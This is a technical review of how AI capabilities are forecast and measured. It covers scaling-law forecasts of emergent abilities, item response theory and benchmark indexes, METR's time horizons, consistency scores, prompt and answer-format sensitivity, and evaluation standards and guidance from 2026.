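The forecast warrants caution because the 10²³ FLOP model already existed, so the researchers knew the answer while developing the method. The forecast also depended on training several models with different seeds at most sizes. With one seed per size, the average error over nine such fits rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The two simpler kinds of hint, which need no teacher, had large errors beyond a tenfold extrapolation. One gave estimates that were too low and the other estimates that were too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

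Results for other model families are encouraging but harder to interpret. Across Delphi and several Qwen and Gemma families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Of these families, only Delphi is a scaling ladder built with a single recipe. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scores zero, because an ordinary curve easily predicts another zero. Those cases matter for a warning system because they would show how often it predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

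### Using forecasts in safety decisions

Suppose a developer plans a model with five times the compute of its last one and worries that the new model will be able to break into company networks unaided. How informative a forecast can be depends first on whether the developer's existing models ever succeed at this.

If smaller models succeed some of the time, the developer can fit a scaling law directly to their scores and extrapolate, provided the data and training recipe stay the same. The developer should allow a wider margin of error than the calculated interval. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* describes a simulation in which standard 95% intervals for the loss had a joint coverage of only 61% at scales beyond the fitted range, and a hard score can be much more sensitive than the loss. The margin matters most when the forecast is near a limit. If a safety rule applies at a score of 50% and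 the forecast is 46%, a typical error of 4 points could put the model at the threshold.

If existing models always fail at a task, fine-tuning and hints are the best tools available for forecasting when the ability will appear. A forecast that the ability is near is a good reason to prepare safeguards before training starts and to test checkpoints often during training. These precautions do little harm if the forecast is wrong. A forecast that the ability is far off deserves much less trust, because a change in the data could bring it forward, and nobody has measured how often such forecasts are wrong. It would be reckless for a developer to skip tests of the finished model, or for a regulator to grant an exemption, because of such a forecast.

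The direct law describes models straight after pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and similar steps can change the scores. Giving the model new tools or more time to think also changes the system whose performance the developer forecast.

The published tests also mostly consist of short questions with known answers, which are very different from the abilities that worry people. To use hints for a cyberattack, someone would first have to produce a successful attack, then replay part of it and let the weaker model finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this approach for agent tasks but haven't tried it. They estimate that a single attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, costs $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, running a weak model thousands of times to detect a one-in-a-thousand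 success rate is impractical.

Regulators also depend on the developer, who owns the small models and chooses which forecast to show. Someone who tries several hints, formulas and validation texts can usually find a combination that gives a reassuring forecast. Registering the forecast before training, with its method and an interval, would prevent this, as Marin did for Delphi's loss. If developers did the same for dangerous abilities and published every result, regulators would eventually know how often reassuring forecasts are wrong.

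## Common scales for different tests and levels of reliability

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, which is part of why forecasting is hard. Models below that range score zero or no better than guessing, and models above it score close to 100%. But if several tests cover overlapping ranges, researchers can link them into one longer scale, on which a jump on one test appears as a short part of a longer trend.

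### Ability minus difficulty

The standard way to link tests is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, in the same units, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Nobody can observe ability, difficulty or discrimination directly, so a program finds the values that best fit a table of which models got which questions right. For multiple-choice questions, the curve can start at the chance of guessing correctly instead of at zero.

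Suppose five models have abilities spaced two units apart, and a is 1. One test has only questions of difficulty 0, while another has equal numbers of questions at difficulties −4, 0 and 4.

| Ability | Accuracy on the uniform test | Accuracy on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 17% |
| −2 | 12% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |

On the uniform test, accuracy rises by 10, 38, 38 and then 10 points, which gives an S-curve. On the mixed test, the same models improve by 16 or 17 points at each step. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came on a test that was close to uniform.

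This doesn't determine how much GPT-3 improved. Doubling *a* and halving every gap between ability and difficulty gives the same curve, so scores on one test can't show whether ability rose a lot or the test separates models sharply. Adding other tests helps because the same abilities then have to fit the scores on all of them.

Under this formula, a question provides information about ability in proportion to a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right 98% of the time provides only about a thirteenth as much. Adaptive tests therefore choose each new question according to the answers so far, and a strong model soon receives only hard ones. This is a drawback for scaling curves because a small and a large model may have no questions in common, and any comparison between them then depends entirely on the difficulty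 estimates.

A fixed short test can use the same idea. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response model to 84,864 graded answers and used it to choose a fifth of their questions for public release. They took the most discriminating questions at each level of difficulty, along with close variants of those questions. Scores on this subset had a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on the full test.

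### One index from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the formula to whole benchmarks. The benchmark score replaces the chance of a correct answer, and the slope is lower for benchmarks whose tasks vary more in difficulty. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable estimates, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. Only differences matter in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark.

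The table gives some of their ability estimates. The last two columns show the results of their formula for two invented benchmarks of difficulty 2.2, with slopes of 8 and 2.

| Model | Estimated ability | Score, slope 8 | Score, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 29% | 45% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 97% | 71% |

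Viewed alone, the steep benchmark shows a jump from 3% for GPT-4o to 65% for o1, but the two models are 0.51 units apart on the index. That is slightly less than a normal year's progress for the best available models, which improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

This trend is measured over release dates, whereas the 2022 definition of emergence concerns scale. Newer models differ from older ones in training methods as well as size, so a straight line over time doesn't show how one family would improve with more compute. To estimate that, Ho and colleagues had only three Llama families with four models each. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.4 units, but the newest family improved much more slowly than the other two.

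Improvement has also sped up over time. The best-fitting break in the trend is in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast made in September 2024 would still have been slightly too low, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived soon afterwards.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could flag such accelerations early. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without an acceleration. A detection is therefore useful mainly as a reason to look more closely.

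### METR's time horizon

Item response theory infers a task's difficulty from models' failures, whereas METR measures it by how long the task takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the 170 tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, while rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run much faster on a graphics card takes 8 hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated one.

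Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and where a task had a finer score, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. They fitted a curve to each agent's results, where t is the human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

This is the item response formula with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. The fitted value h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

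These attempts all get pass-or-fail scores, yet the trend is smooth because the tasks range from one second to many hours, so some are always near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found a similar rate after enlarging the set of tasks in January.

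By then, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Few tasks were very long, and the human times for those were more often guesses. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

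In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought that prediction was much too low. The November figure is close to the original prediction, although the new tasks make the comparison imperfect.

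Models did worse on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A task that takes people ten times as long isn't always much harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while going from 30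 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. Measuring ability in human time can thus create a jump, much as scoring by exact match can.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the software's maintainers did. Even among contractors, times vary widely. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, so estimates of the strongest models' horizons may be too high.

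The rate of growth is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which would make those tasks seem too short, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

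METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method beyond software and research to tasks such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, though the data for many of them are less robust. The trends were again exponential, but the horizons differed greatly between domains. A horizon of 27 hours therefore applies to the kind of task tested, not to intellectual work in general.

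### From 50% to 80% success

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about half the time on 27-hour tasks, and many users need better odds. If s is the slope of the fitted curve per doubling of task length, the horizon for a success rate p is

$$h_p = h \times 2^{-\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For 80% success, the logarithm is 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, or about a fifth as long. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives:

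| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. Both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, so a stricter threshold delays the date when agents can handle a given task but hardly changes the trend.

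The bottom rows of the table are much less certain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Occasional failures on easy tasks can distort even the 50% horizon. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A small change in a published horizon may therefore have little to do with performance on long tasks.

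### Succeeding once or every time

A time horizon is based on the average success rate over many tasks. A user may also want to know what happens when the model attempts the same task repeatedly. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then over k tries

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, then for k = 5 they are 99.8% and 16.8%. One success is enough if a program can pick out the correct answer, as a proof checker can, or if an attacker can keep trying until something works. An agent that pays invoices has to succeed every time.

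The probability of succeeding on all k tries follows the same product rule as exact match, with tries in place of tokens. Requiring more successes therefore moves the rise of a scaling curve towards larger models, while accepting any success moves it towards smaller ones, so the same ability can seem to emerge at two very different model sizes.

An average score isn't enough to calculate either probability, because some tasks are easier than others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rate on the tasks with mixed results is 50%. It would then succeed at least once in five tries on 66% of all the tasks, and every time on 34%. If it had a 50% chance on every task instead,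 its average score would be the same, but those figures would be 97% and 3%.

To measure consistency, an evaluator has to ask the same question repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues did this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

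$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If five of six answers are correct, pass^4, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, is 5/15, or 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%. The strictest score multiplies pass^4 across the four variants, which gives the chance that all 16 drawn answers are correct.

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
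|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The models in the table are almost indistinguishable when only one of the 16 answers has to be right. That score can also hide improvement within one model. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for getting all 16 right rose from 63% to 81%, while its score for getting at least one right stayed at 100%.

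If tries were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy on a single try would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it got most questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

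The 86% doesn't show how reliable these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. It also can't be compared with the human score of 91%, because people answered only one question from each family, once each.

### Gains that an index can hide

Item response theory and the index from Ho and colleagues both describe a model's ability with a single number. This works well as a summary, but some models have unusual strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's current index uses the same method, and the two models that roughly tie on it were far apart when Epoch AI graded real work by hand.

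People and models also struggle with different things, so a single number can't capture difficulty for both. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The researchers had picked questions that models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the result is still a reason to doubt that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

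Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. No measure of AI ability has a unit that, like a degree Celsius, represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. Four models with accuracies of 0.08%, 0.8%, 8% and 80% improve in equal steps on a logarithmic axis, but on the item response scale the last step is about 1.6 times as large as the others. The same scores can therefore show steady progress or acceleration, depending on the scale. A common scale can rank models and show when a result departs from an earlier trend, but it can't prove that ability grew smoothly.

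For safety, the most serious problem with an index is that it can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Suppose an index averages 20 tests, and a new model scores 80% on a hacking test where its predecessor scored 0%, while the other scores stay the same. The average rises by 4 points, which looks like ordinary progress.

Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one machine learning task in METR's set, while Opus 4.6, the next version, succeeded every time. When METR left out the public tasks, which include this one and make up roughly 15% of the set, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all the newer model's gains on the public tasks came from a handful of similar machine learning problems. The 12-hour headline figure therefore depended heavily on one type of work, which readers couldn't tell from the figure alone.

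Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the gap between each test score and the score the index predicts. A model that scores 60% on a hacking test where the index predicts 5% deserves attention, even if its overall trend is smooth. But the prediction depends on knowing how difficult the test is. If every earlier model scored zero, the formula can only show that the test's difficulty is above their abilities. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast based on an overestimate would predict the onset too late.

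## Prompts, answer formats and standard evaluation procedures

An index that combines many benchmarks assumes that scores from different sources are comparable, but often they aren't. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores on ARC Challenge and found that those for Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. The lowest score came from a test without solved examples, and the highest came from one with 25 solved examples and lettered answer options. The gap between models also varied by source. The newer Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on Hugging Face's leaderboard but by 11 points in Meta's own figures.

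### Letters or option text

Evaluators commonly put multiple-choice questions to a language model in one of two formats. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the option-text format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option as a continuation. For example, if the question is what Earth's core mainly consists of and iron is option B, the model must give the highest probability to "B" in the letter format and to "iron" in the option-text format.

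People answer such tests by letter, but this format also requires a language model to connect each letter with the text beside it and then answer with the letter alone. Comparing the probabilities of "iron" and "quartz" as the next word is much closer to what the model does in training. A small model may therefore give the correct word a higher probability than the other options and still give all four letters about the same probability.

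Gu, Tafjord and colleagues scored 15 models in both formats. All were base models, which have had no instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). These are some of their MMLU results, where guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Letters | Option text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia, 6.7 billion | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 28.0% | 42.1% |
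| Llama 2, 7 billion | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 79.8% | 60.7% |

With option text, Falcon and the smaller Llama 2 score about 2 points apart. The letter scores alone would suggest that an ability appears between them. The gap between the two formats is even larger on ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, where Falcon scored 25% with letters and 81% with option text. Falcon could evidently identify many of the correct answers but couldn't give them as letters.

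The same thing happens within a single training run. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its option-text score was informative much earlier but later levelled off, while the letter score kept rising.

The answer format matters for claimed jumps on MMLU because evaluators almost always have models answer with letters. It may also explain why MMLU jumps even under continuous metrics. If a model can't link options to their letters, it will keep giving the right letter about a quarter of the probability, however much it learns about law or chemistry. The models in which Du and colleagues found a loss threshold answered with letters, so rescoring the same checkpoints with option text would show how much of the threshold comes from the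 format.

With option text, a model can't sensibly choose "none of the above" because it doesn't see the other options, and strong models do much worse than they should. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 69% on ARC Challenge with option text and 94% with letters. The evaluator also has to correct for the length of the options, which can introduce a bias. On yes-or-no questions, for example, dividing the log-probability by the number of characters favours "yes" because it is one letter longer. Some small models may also beat the 25% expected from guessing only because correct answers tend to sound more natural than wrong ones, whatever the question.

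### Practice with the test format

Whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions by letter depends on more than its size. StableLM 2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 70% on ARC Easy with letters, far above the much larger Falcon. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that StableLM 2's developers had reworded some of its training data to look more like question answering, and that OLMo-7B-0424 (OLMo 1.7) had instruction data in its pretraining mix. OLMo 1.7 scored 54% on MMLU with letters, compared with 28% for the original OLMo of the same size, but with option text it scored only 42.4%, compared with 40.5%.

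Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, because the training data needn't contain any test questions. To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

Here r is the chance score, c_e is the point at which accuracy starts to rise with training compute C, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. At the same compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

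They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models lost their advantage, and many older ones rose well above chance. With more practice data, the flat start of the curve gradually disappeared, and much smaller models became useful for predicting the scores of larger ones.

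Leaked test questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score using the text of the answer options. The newer models showed an advantage on these benchmarks only after the researchers reformatted the questions so that models answered with a letter.

For MMLU, this is the most convincing explanation of the jump so far. The practice questions contain about 30 million tokens, which is hardly enough to teach a model 57 subjects, so most of the gain must come from learning the format. The argument is weaker for GSM8K, because the practice data was about 600,000 maths problems with solutions, which could have taught the models some of the ability itself. Even when a jump disappears after fine-tuning, people who use the model without fine-tuning still see it.

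Instruction tuning doesn't always solve the problem. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of Finnish tests, scored instruction-tuned models with both option text and letters, using five prompts for each. Letters often gave slightly higher scores, but in one comparison all four models scored over 60% with option text and stayed near chance with letters.

### Wording, separators and solved examples

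Scores also depend on prompt details that a person would barely notice. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 symbols and punctuation marks. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst symbol was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could rank any model first by choosing the symbol. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

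These gaps exaggerate the usual effect, since they compare the best and worst of 30 attempts, and trying more symbols can only widen them. GPT-4o averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so its result with the question mark was an outlier. Larger models didn't have smaller gaps, however. On CommonsenseQA, the gap was 29 points for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 40 points for the one with 70 billion.

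A scaling curve can mislead if one model in the family does unusually badly with the chosen prompt. Suppose a model usually scores 45% but scores 28% with this prompt, while the next larger model scores its usual 50%. The curve then shows an improvement of 22 percentage points instead of 5.

Scores seem to vary much less between sensible prompts. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues changed the labels, the wording and three of the five solved examples in their prompts, for five models on three tests. None of these changes moved a score by more than 2.8 points, which is close to the sampling error. They use five examples because adding more rarely makes a meaningful difference.

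Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, helps some models but not others. On MMLU, it raised the score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and slightly lowered the base model's score. A curve that mixes base and tuned models can therefore bend where the type of model changes.

Most of these results are about models from 2023 and 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a review from October 2026, still treats prompt sensitivity as a general problem, but some of its striking figures come from Llama 2. In that family, the standard deviation between prompts rose from 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter chat model to 16 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The best recent evidence is Kelly and colleagues' consistency test, in which some current models did far better than others. The test's variants are separate questions, so it measures other kinds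 of inconsistency as well as sensitivity to wording.

### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on up to six benchmarks with twelve prompts each. When they scored Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge by the probabilities of the listed options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when they let the model write its answer and had another model judge whether it matched the correct one. Model rankings also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for four open models.

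The comparison changes both the grader and the form of the answer, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. On the MATH benchmark, where both methods grade written answers, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. A well-designed program may be enough to grade answers that have a definite form.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their own human grading supports a more cautious conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the sampled questions got the same verdict under all twelve prompts. Verdicts on individual questions can change in this way even when the average score stays stable.

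### What the existing standards settle

Evaluators have tried to settle these choices in different ways. HELM, a Stanford project, runs many models through one setup. The evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is software that supports many setups and lets the user choose. Both help people repeat a test if they know the settings. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues complain that the reasons for the settings are often not given and that most developers choose their own settings when they release a model.

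Their alternative, OLMES, is much more detailed. It fixes the exact prompts for ten multiple-choice tests, the five solved examples for each and the correction for option length. It also puts a space before each answer letter, because most tokenizers otherwise treat the letter in the list and the letter in the answer as different tokens. OLMES runs every test in both formats for each model and uses the higher score.

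Taking the higher of the two scores is a fair way to compare weak and strong models, but a poor way to study a jump in performance. The resulting curve uses option-text scores for the small models and letter scores for the large ones, so a bend may reflect only the change in format. A paper about emergence should plot both scores. OLMES also samples 1,000 questions from most of the larger tests, on the grounds that prompt formatting matters more than the extra questions. This sample is adequate for ranking models, but it makes rare successes harder to detect.

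OLMES does not cover written answers, chain-of-thought prompts or the splitting of prompts into chat messages, all of which are central to testing current models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the best-documented case of its use, in which the Allen Institute for AI applied it to its own OLMo 2 models, but adoption is hard to judge from this case because the same institute wrote the standard.

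Even a shared procedure is of limited use if evaluators publish only the final score. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026) that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to check or build on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping a record of the model version, the company serving the model, the exact code, every setting and the full logs of both the model and the grader.

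### Official guidance in 2026

Governments and their institutes have published much advice, but a lot of it is still in draft, and none of it specifies a single prompt for evaluators to use. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, a guide to benchmark testing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and comments closed on 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST has since drafted a separate guide to measuring uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until 22 February 2027.

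In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a benchmark score and estimate how difficult each question is. They demonstrate the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It could help researchers judge whether a jump in score is larger than the uncertainty around it, but not whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

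The International Network's guide, completed in July 2026, is the most useful of these for testing emergence. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. The guide is advisory, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents in detail.

The International Network says that answers should always be scored the same way for every model. The prompts and settings used to produce them may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its ability. Evaluators who adjust prompts should do so on one set of questions and report results on another.

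As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and 20–30% for the final result. This split would be a bad choice for a small test of a rare ability. With 200 questions, only about 50 would remain for the final result, and a model that got all of them wrong could still have a true accuracy of almost 6%.

The EU's requirement is firmer but more general. The safety chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the test). Two developers could use different prompts, get different curves and both comply.

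### Does the benchmark measure the ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Even a perfectly repeatable test can have low construct validity. MMLU with lettered answers is an example when used to test a small model's knowledge, because the score depends mostly on a different skill.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, asked 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

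Two examples from Bean and colleagues show how a benchmark's design could create or hide a jump in scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a structured format such as JSON, a strict way of writing data. A model that can't produce valid JSON could fail every question, and the next model could pass many of them just because it gets the format right. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format on its own and allowing retries. The other example is AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so good results may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

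One way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores correlate more strongly with scores on tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 benchmarks. A similar check for a claim of emergence is whether the ability appears at about the same model size on two tests that share neither questions nor format.

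### A protocol for testing a claim of emergence

Suppose a developer claims that the ability to work out payment deadlines emerges in its models. A typical question is when an invoice dated 17 November is due if the customer has 45 days to pay. The answer is 1 January. The developer has eight models, each twice the size of the last and trained with the same recipe. A convincing test would go like this:

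1. Write down the claim before testing the larger models. "Absent" might mean an accuracy below 1%, and "present" one above 50%. Register a forecast for the larger models based on the smaller ones, because under the 2022 definition an ability is emergent only if such a forecast would have failed.
2. Choose the main metric for its meaning. Here only the correct date should count, since a payment that is one day late is late.
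3. Add a continuous metric, such as the log-probability of the correct date. Record the probabilities of likely mistakes too, such as 31 December and 2 January, in case the model is only getting better at writing dates.
4. Generate 2,000 questions at random from a stated range of dates and payment periods. Set aside a separate group for trying out prompts.
5. Fix ten sensible prompts in advance, including some with lettered options and some that ask for written reasoning, and publish the score for each.
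6. Train several seeds at each size, or at least at the smaller sizes, because a single run may be unusually lucky or unlucky.
7. Compare the grader with human verdicts for every model. It has to accept "1 January", "January 1st" and "New Year's Day".
8. Calculate intervals that include the variation between questions, prompts and seeds.
9. Repeat the test after fine-tuning every model on the same small set of other date questions.
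10. Release every question, prompt, output, probability and verdict.

Using several prompts needn't require more answers. If the evaluator divides n questions evenly among P prompts, and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between prompts, the standard error of an average accuracy p is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{P} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 2,000 questions, an accuracy of 50% and a σ of 3 points, the error is 3.2 points for one prompt and 1.5 points when the questions are split among ten prompts. Asking every question with every prompt takes ten times as many model calls and makes the average only a little more precise, but it shows which answers depend on the wording.

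The results would support different claims:

| Result | What the developer could claim |
|---|---|
| Accuracy jumps as the forecast predicted | The rise is steep but predictable, so the ability isn't emergent under the 2022 definition |
| Accuracy jumps and the forecast missed it, although the log-probability rose steadily | The ability is emergent under that definition, but there were signs of progress |
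| Accuracy and log-probability both stay flat and then rise at the same size, with most prompts and seeds | The models suddenly began to improve at the task itself |
| The jump appears only with letters or one particular wording | Larger models learned to handle that kind of prompt |
| The jump disappears after the same fine-tuning | Smaller models need only a little practice to do the task |
| Each seed jumps at a different size | Larger models are more likely to learn the task, but there is no fixed threshold |

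More than one of these can be true at once, and all of them apply only to this family of models and its training data. The first two also depend on the forecaster, because almost any ability is emergent to someone who forecasts badly. The developer should therefore register several forecasts, including one from each standard method.

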